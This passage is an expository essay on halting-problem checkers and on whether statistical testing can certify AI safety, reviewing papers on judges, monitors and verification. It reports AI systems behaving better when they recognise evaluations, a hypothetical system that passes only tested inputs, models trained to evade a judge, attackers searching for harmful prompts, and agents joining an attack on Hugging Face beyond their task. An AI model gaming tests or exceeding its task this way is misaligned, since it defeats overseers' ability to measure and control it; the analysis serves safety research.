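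Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result". He invents a language, SpaciousC++, in which a program stops immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Any C++ program can be turned into a SpaciousC++ program by putting enough spaces in front of it, so the language is as powerful as C++. But almost all SpaciousC++ programs stop immediately, so a checker that only looks for the spaces is right about almost all of them.

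### Languages that waste no space

In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015), Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen exclude such tricks by requiring the language to be *optimal*. Programs are bit strings that take no input. A language is optimal if, for every other language, there is a constant c such that any output with a program of L bits in the other language has a program of at most L + c bits in this one. SpaciousC++ is not optimal because it doubles the length of programs.

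A checker fails on a program if it gives a wrong answer or none. Building on work by Nancy Lynch, Schnorr and others, Bienvenu and colleagues prove three facts about the share of programs of up to n bits on which a checker fails:

- For every checker, there is a positive constant such that the share stays above it for all large enough n.
- There is also a single positive constant, the same for all checkers, that every checker's share exceeds for infinitely many n.
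- For any ε > 0, some checker's share is below ε for infinitely many n.

The proof of the first fact uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Let Hₙ be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. If we know n and Hₙ, we can run all these programs side by side until Hₙ of them have halted, and then print the first string that none of them has output. No program of up to n bits outputs this string. But if Hₙ had a short enough description, we could combine it with this procedure to make such a program. Describing Hₙ therefore takes at least n − c bits for some constant c, even when n is known.

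Suppose a checker fails on at most a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the programs. We run it on all of them until it has answered for all but that fraction, and count the "yes" answers. This count differs from Hₙ by at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ⁺², so we can correct it to Hₙ with about n − d bits. The correction, the checker's code and a few bits to specify d together describe Hₙ. This description must have at least n − c bits, so d cannot be much larger than the length of the checker's code.

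This bound is weak for checkers of ordinary size. For a checker with 1,000 bytes of code, or 8,000 bits, the argument guarantees failures on only about one program in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. The proof of the second fact gets a constant that works for all checkers by choosing lengths n whose binary digits begin with the checker's code, so that the code can be read from n and takes no extra bits. For this checker, such lengths are around 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ bits or more. Neither bound rules out a checker that rarely fails on programs of realistic length. A checker could be right about every program of up to n bits if its code contained Hₙ, which takes about n bits, but no algorithm can compute Hₙ for every n.

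The third fact also relies on a number that always exists but that no algorithm can find for every optimal language. Suppose that, as program length grows, the share of programs that halt keeps returning to values near 0.305 but eventually stays below 0.306. A checker with the number 0.30 built in can search for lengths at which more than 30 percent of programs halt. At such a length, it runs all the programs until 30 percent have halted, then answers "yes" for those and "no" for the rest. It is wrong about at most 0.6 percent of the programs of that length.

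The third fact can fail if the checker may give no answer but never a wrong one. It fails for every language into which an algorithm can translate programs from any other language while adding at most a constant number of bits and preserving whether they halt. It holds for optimal languages in which the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order. In those languages, good bounds on how many programs halt also show which ones do.

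### The share of programs that halt has no limit

In an optimal language, the share of halting programs never converges as programs get longer. If an algorithm could predict the share to within 1/2ᵈ, a correction of about n − d bits would again give Hₙ. So for any computable sequence of predictions, the errors eventually stay above some positive constant.

Let the predictions run through 1/2, then 1/3 and 2/3, then 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, and so on. They come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1 infinitely often. If the share of halting programs had a limit, some predictions would come arbitrarily close to the share, which is impossible.

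### Checkers that toss coins

The first two facts still hold for a checker that tosses coins, if we average its failures over both the programs and its coin tosses.

Coin tosses do help in one unusual sense, when the checker uses a single endless sequence of tosses for all its answers, so that each sequence fixes a complete list. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a checker that, with positive probability, produces a list whose share of errors comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many lengths. No checker without coins can do this. The checker draws program lengths and time limits at random and answers "yes" for programs that halt within the limit for their length. With positive probability, the limits are long enough for infinitely many lengths.

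This is compatible with the theorem of de Leeuw and colleagues about what machines with coins can list, because different tosses give different lists and each list can have probability zero. The lengths at which a list has few errors also vary from list to list, so the average accuracy over all tosses can be poor at every length. The advantage disappears if the list must have few errors at *all* large lengths, or if the checker may leave some questions unanswered but must never answer wrongly.

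### Do most programs stop quickly or never halt?

A program that has run for a long time may seem unlikely ever to halt. Calude and Stay try to make this intuition precise in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*. They assume a computable probability distribution over running times and calculate a cutoff T after which the probability of halting is below 1/2ᵏ.

In their main example, the probability of time i shrinks at least as fast as 1/2ⁱ, so T is only k plus a constant. But a program that counts to a million and stops is still running long after time T. The calculation doesn't use the program and, as Valmari points out, shows only that times beyond T have a total probability below 1/2ᵏ under the assumed distribution.

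By contrast, no computable cutoff can guarantee, for every n and k, that at most a 1/2ᵏ share of the *programs* of up to n bits halt after it. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that by the time at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the halting programs of up to n bits are still running, at least BB(k) steps have passed, apart from a logarithmic correction to k. Here BB(k) is the longest running time of any halting program of up to k bits, and it grows faster than any computable function.

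Their result also supports part of the title's claim, because it shows that most halting programs finish long before the slowest ones. After BB(n/2) steps, only about 2ⁿᐟ² halting programs are still running. For n = 100, that is roughly one in 10¹⁵ of all programs of that size.

Calude and Stay's second argument doesn't assume a distribution. A program's halting time has a short description: the program plus an instruction to count its steps. Few large numbers have such short descriptions, so the times at which a program of N bits can halt become very sparse after about 2²ᴺ steps. But sparse halting times don't make halting unlikely, because a program's halting time isn't chosen at random from all numbers.

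They acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of machine and that the cutoffs are impractical. Their program for testing Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has 3,484 bits, and its cutoff is more than 2⁶⁹⁶⁹ steps.

### A prior that discounts slow programs

Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, derive the distribution of running times from the programs themselves. An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever we stop it, along with a measure of the answer's quality. Theirs computes a cutoff time for a chosen ε, runs the program until that time, and outputs that the program will never halt if it hasn't halted by then.

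They number the programs 1, 2, 3, … and give program x a weight of 1/2ˣ divided by its running time t. Programs that never halt get weight 0. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. The cutoff is a time that halting programs exceed with probability at most ε.

This distribution is computable only because of the division by t. After we run every program for s steps, those still running can add at most 1/s to the total weight, whether or not they halt. Without the division, the total would be h, the uncomputable termination probability from the first section. No algorithm could then find a cutoff for every ε, because it would compute h. We avoid the halting problem by assuming that slow programs are rare, so a program that takes a million steps keeps only a millionth of its weight.

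The error probability also differs from the probability a user would want. The paper introduces it as the probability that the program may eventually stop, but the bound applies to the probability that a *halting* program runs longer than the cutoff. As with a passed ProbTest check, the probability the user wants also depends on how common the other kind of program is, in this case programs that never halt.

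Calude and Dumitrescu suggest checking the distribution against the running times of programs that have halted. *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) describes a later version of the algorithm that builds its model from observed running times. In both cases, the data leave out the programs that the cutoff misjudges, which are those that will halt but haven't yet.

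### How the programs are written and drawn

The table compares how well checkers can do under different ways of writing programs.

| Programs | Share on which a checker fails |
|---|---|
| Turing machines, one-way tape | Can fall to zero |
| Turing machines, two-way tape | Unknown whether it can fall to zero |
| Normalized Turing machines | Cannot fall to zero if the checker is never wrong |
| Programs followed by junk they cannot read, run without input | Can be as small as we like at every length |
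| Optimal languages | Stays above a positive constant that depends on the checker |
| C++ without comments, paired with an input file | Stays above such a constant if the checker is never wrong |

The last three rows are about how densely a program or its input can store information. If programs can end in unreadable junk, most long programs are short ones with junk attached, so a lookup table for the short ones is enough. Valmari excludes comments from C++ for a similar reason. But an input file can hold any data without wasting space, which a program can use to defeat a checker.

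The typical behavior of programs can even reverse when the notation changes. The λ-calculus and combinatory logic are two notations for functions, and an algorithm can translate the first into the second. *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) proves that for almost all large λ-calculus expressions, every way of evaluating them ends. For almost all large expressions in combinatory logic, some way of evaluating them goes on forever, because a large random expression almost always contains any given smaller one, including one that never finishes.

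None of these ways of counting reflects how people choose which programs to write, so a more relevant test is to try a checker on programs from practice. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested whether language models could tell if C programs from the software verification competition SV-COMP terminate. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, and the models were competitive without prompts tailored to the benchmark. The paper presents these results as a description of how models behave on such tasks, not as definitive evidence that they can reason about programs in general.

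An error rate measured this way covers only the kinds of programs whose termination someone has been able to determine, because scoring a checker requires knowing the right answers.

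## Do statistical guarantees answer the argument that AI safety cannot be proved?

Statistical guarantees answer part of the argument. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is harmful, but a tester can bound how often one AI system causes harm on inputs like those tested. Testing can't show that a system is safe on every input, and this matters most when people search for inputs that make it fail.

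### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the usual reduction from the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). A program that runs an ordinary program Q on an input x in isolation and then carries out some harmful action causes harm exactly when Q halts on x. Therefore no checker can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that the superintelligence can run any program and that the harmful action is among its instructions.

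A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about the one they are building. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER added that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

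The assumption that the AI runs any program matters because it makes the argument apply to a single system. If one fixed AI runs whatever program it receives, no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm. But it is easy to decide whether this AI is safe on every input. It isn't, because one possible input tells it to carry out the harmful action.

That task is unnecessary if a monitor can recognise the harmful action. The monitor can let the AI run Q and block the action if the program reaches it, without predicting whether Q halts. In practice, recognising harm is hard, and the proof avoids this difficulty by representing harm as a single labelled instruction.

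*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from theorems of Gödel and Turing that the behavior of any sufficiently expressive AI is undecidable. Here too, the undecidability concerns an infinite family of questions, since whether a single run on a single input causes harm has a fixed yes-or-no answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checkers might achieve an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This concedes too much for arbitrary programs. Randomness doesn't make such questions decidable, and in languages that encode programs without wasting space, every checker fails on a share of programs that doesn't shrink to zero. Small error rates are possible when estimating how often one given system causes harm, which is a different question.

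### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. They assume a judge, a computable function that accepts or rejects each output given its input. If a neural network takes inputs of L bits and always halts, an algorithm can decide whether it is aligned by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and applying the judge to each output. This would take far too long for realistic L.

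They prefer a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces rejected outputs with one the judge accepts. The filtered system then passes the judge's check on every input, so the remaining problem is to write a good judge.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but this requires a limit on the inputs as well. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program Q for n steps, and outputs something harmful if Q has halted by then. The first program always halts, but it is safe on every input exactly when Q never halts, which is undecidable in general. Their neural networks avoid this problem because the inputs have a fixed length.

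A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and its operator can stop it after a fixed number. Melo and colleagues warn that an AI agent may call the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which has no such limit unless someone adds one. They suggest a step counter for the whole system.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a check covers one fixed system and not its successors. An AI that modifies itself may end up in a different finite configuration, and by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide for every requirement whether it holds in all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if the rules for self-modification make some safe programs unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its status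 as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always returns a number other than 13, and each modification adds 2 to every output. This modification rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns the program that always returns 11, which is safe, into one that returns 13. But the program that always returns 0 turns into programs that return 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its behaviour keeps changing, and every version is safe because its output is always even.

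An AI that can rewrite everything except its filter would likewise keep its guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, though it limits self-improvement somewhat. Without such a restriction, each new version needs its own check, and it runs unchecked if a developer deploys it before that check finishes.

### Agarwal's two classifiers

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no checker can meet three requirements at once: never certify a misaligned system, certify every aligned one, and finish in polynomial time. The paper gives two reasons, which it calls the semantic and statistical barriers.

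The semantic barrier is that checking that a property holds on every input is NP-hard for simple neural networks and undecidable for systems that can simulate any program. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not in the undecidable class, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

The statistical barrier is that finitely many queries can't establish a property of infinitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with classifiers that read a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If every query falls outside this interval, the checker gets the same answers from both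 and must either certify the misaligned one or reject the aligned one.

Now suppose the checker draws its queries uniformly at random. Each query misses the interval with probability 0.98, so n queries all miss it with probability 0.98ⁿ. For n = 149 this is 0.0493, so the checker distinguishes the two classifiers with probability above 95 percent. With 342 queries, the probability is above 99.9 percent.

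In the proof, Agarwal chooses the two classifiers after the queries are known. If the queries are random, the classifiers have to be chosen first, and if they differ on 2 percent of inputs, most sets of 149 queries will include one of those inputs. When a set includes none of them, the checker can still certify the misaligned classifier. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that never errs, but not one with a small failure probability. Agarwal accepts this and says statistical assurance remains possible once the first requirement is relaxed.

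So few queries are enough because the checker knows both candidates. Without that knowledge, it can still solve the gap version of the question. For any system that outputs 0 or 1, 14,979 random queries are enough to tell whether the share of ones is at least 96 percent or at most 94 percent, with a 5 percent probability of error.

Even a checker that is not allowed to err can separate these two classifiers with a single query at x = 0.05. Agarwal also proves that any deterministic checker must reject some aligned classifiers, but the proof depends on moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the checker has chosen its queries. A real checker would be given the requirement in advance. Agarwal's definition also gives the checker the system itself, so it could read θ and compare it with 0.05. Reading the weights of a large neural network doesn't settle the question as easily,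 but that difficulty comes from the semantic barrier.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast method that tracks upper and lower bounds through the network certified up to 49 percent of the square and failed at 64 percent and above. The experiment measures how loose this method's bounds are, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the impossibility result. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear in each one, so a computer can quickly find the network's exact minimum over the square by checking the regions' corners.

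Exact thresholds remain a problem. A checker needs about 3 trillion random queries to distinguish θ = 0.05 from a θ that is larger by one part in a trillion, and no fixed number of queries works for every θ. Nor can any number of successful queries confirm that a property holds on every input.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying safety remains intractable even with a tolerance for error. But Yao's definition of safety with a tolerance requires every input, and every input close to it, to be safe, which is no weaker than requiring safety on every input. Yao also defines a system's alignment error as the share of inputs on which it is unsafe, which a tester can estimate by sampling.

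### A language model with capped output

Suppose a language model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities and stops after at most 1,000 tokens. It can then produce roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts, a finite number but far too many to list. Every run ends, so undecidability doesn't prevent us from finding the probability of a given kind of output. The number of samples needed to estimate this probability doesn't depend on the number of possible texts.

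Even after a run has finished, whether its output is harmful can be undecidable. If the model writes a program, no algorithm can determine in general whether that program would ever do damage, but testers can check something narrower, for example whether it does damage within an hour on a test computer. For other harms, such as bad medical advice, a person or another model has to judge the transcript.

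### Judges that make mistakes

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a few responses labelled by people and many labelled by a model judge. Suppose the judge flags a share T of harmful responses and a share F of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is r, it flags

F + (T − F) · r

of all responses. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, the flagged share is 5 percent when r = 0 and 5.85 percent when r = 1 percent.

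The tester has to estimate T and F from the human labels. With 1,000 harmless responses, the typical error in F is about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between those two flagged shares. More labels from the judge don't reduce this error. To detect a failure rate of one in a million this way, the tester would need tens of billions of human labels, far more than the 3 million needed if people checked the responses directly.

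Feng and colleagues state that their test limits the probability of certifying an unsafe model, even with small samples. But its formula relies on the same bell-curve approximation as the Wald interval, so it can fail in the same way. Suppose the maximum allowed failure rate is 5 percent and the true rate is exactly 5 percent, so the model should not pass. The judge flags 80 percent of harmful responses and no harmless ones, so it flags about 4 percent of 10,000 responses.

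If the human-labelled set contains five harmful responses, the judge catches all five with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. When that happens, the formula treats the judge as perfect and passes any model with a flagged share below 4.64 percent. So the test wrongly certifies this model about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. A Clopper–Pearson bound would avoid the mistake, because catching five out of five shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the judge catches at least 55 percent of harmful responses.

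Training a model against a judge can also make the judge less reliable. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that invalidate a certificate, so that a system appears certified while violating its safety constraints. Suppose 10 percent of a model's responses are harmful and the judge catches 90 percent of those. If developers train the model until the judge finds no harmful responses, 1 percent of responses may still be harmful, and the judge would catch none of them, so the 90 percent detection rate measured before training would no longer apply.

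Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tune an existing safety judge and use the same labelled data to bound the judge's own error rate. Reusing training data is normally invalid, because the judge may fit those examples by luck. They limit this effect by compressing the changes made in training, in one case from 576 bits to 80. At most 2⁸⁰ different judges are then possible, and we can divide among them the allowed probability that the bound fails. In a simplified version of their bound, with 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the judge's true error rate is at most 5.4 percentage points above its observed rate. With 576 bits, the margin is 14.2 points.

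This bound applies to the judge's average error. When harmful responses are rare, that error can be low even if the judge misses all of them. If 1 percent of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe is wrong only 1 percent of the time.

### Tests that differ from real use

Lamb and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the monitored model, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same after certification. Gumbau Mezquita gives an example of a system that changes between tests. At stage t, the testers check the inputs 0, 1, …, t, and the system behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and fails on all larger ones. Before each new stage, it changes so that it also passes the next test, and so it always has a perfect score. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to every checker that looks at finitely many inputs and passes a system whenever it finds no fault.

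The construction requires knowing the test inputs in advance. If testers instead draw inputs at random from real use after the system is fixed, they are likely to miss a failure only if it is rare in real use. For example, if inputs larger than t make up 1 percent of real use, 459 random inputs include at least one of them with 99 percent probability.

Gumbau Mezquita also criticises the practice of certifying a system at 99.9 percent confidence, letting it change once and certifying it again. Fresh random tests make each certificate valid, but the chances of error add up. If 1,000 successive versions should all fail, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 63 percent. Testers can limit this risk by allowing a smaller error probability for each new version, as a confidence sequence does for each new run.

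Random tests don't help if the system can recognise them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. A failure rate measured on such benchmarks may underestimate the rate in ordinary use, however many prompts the testers try.

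### People who search for failures

A failure rate measured on ordinary users doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve. If one prompt in a million makes a model produce something harmful, an attacker who tries a million random prompts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding. A skilled attacker needs fewer attempts and can publish the successful prompt for others to use.

Testers can treat an attacker's entire effort as one run. Suppose they choose 299 people at random from a group of skilled attackers, give each a week, and none succeeds. They can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of that group would succeed in a week. The result doesn't cover attackers with more time or techniques invented later.

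A developer facing an attacker with unlimited time needs a property that holds on every input, and sampling can't establish that. Filtering prompts may not be enough either. Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Rare failures and hard limits

Großmann grants that the impossibility theorems are worst-case results and don't show that every system is hard to verify. The paper's best argument is that even rare failures add up at scale. If people use a model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. Yao adds that the acceptable failure rate falls as systems become able to do more damage, and puts it at one in a billion or less for highly capable systems. Showing this by sampling alone would take 3 billion runs without a failure, and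 each run would need a reliable judgement of whether it had failed.

Failures may also depend on one another. Großmann cites METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but continued, partly because its "peers" were doing the same. A failure rate measured on agents working alone doesn't show how they will behave when they can influence one another.

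The best case for guarantees combines a proof with sampling. Suppose an AI agent makes payments, and ordinary code outside its control rejects any payment above $100. A proof about that short code covers every input, including an attacker's, whatever the model does. It also shows that no single payment can lose more than $100, so 18,445 test payments are enough to estimate the average loss per payment to within $1 at 95 percent confidence, as long as the tests match real use.

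Großmann objects that such guarantees depend on the right specification and an accurate model of the world. To guarantee the payment limit, developers mainly have to make sure that every payment passes through the code that checks it. But nobody has specified a requirement such as "never give harmful advice" precisely enough to base a proof on it.
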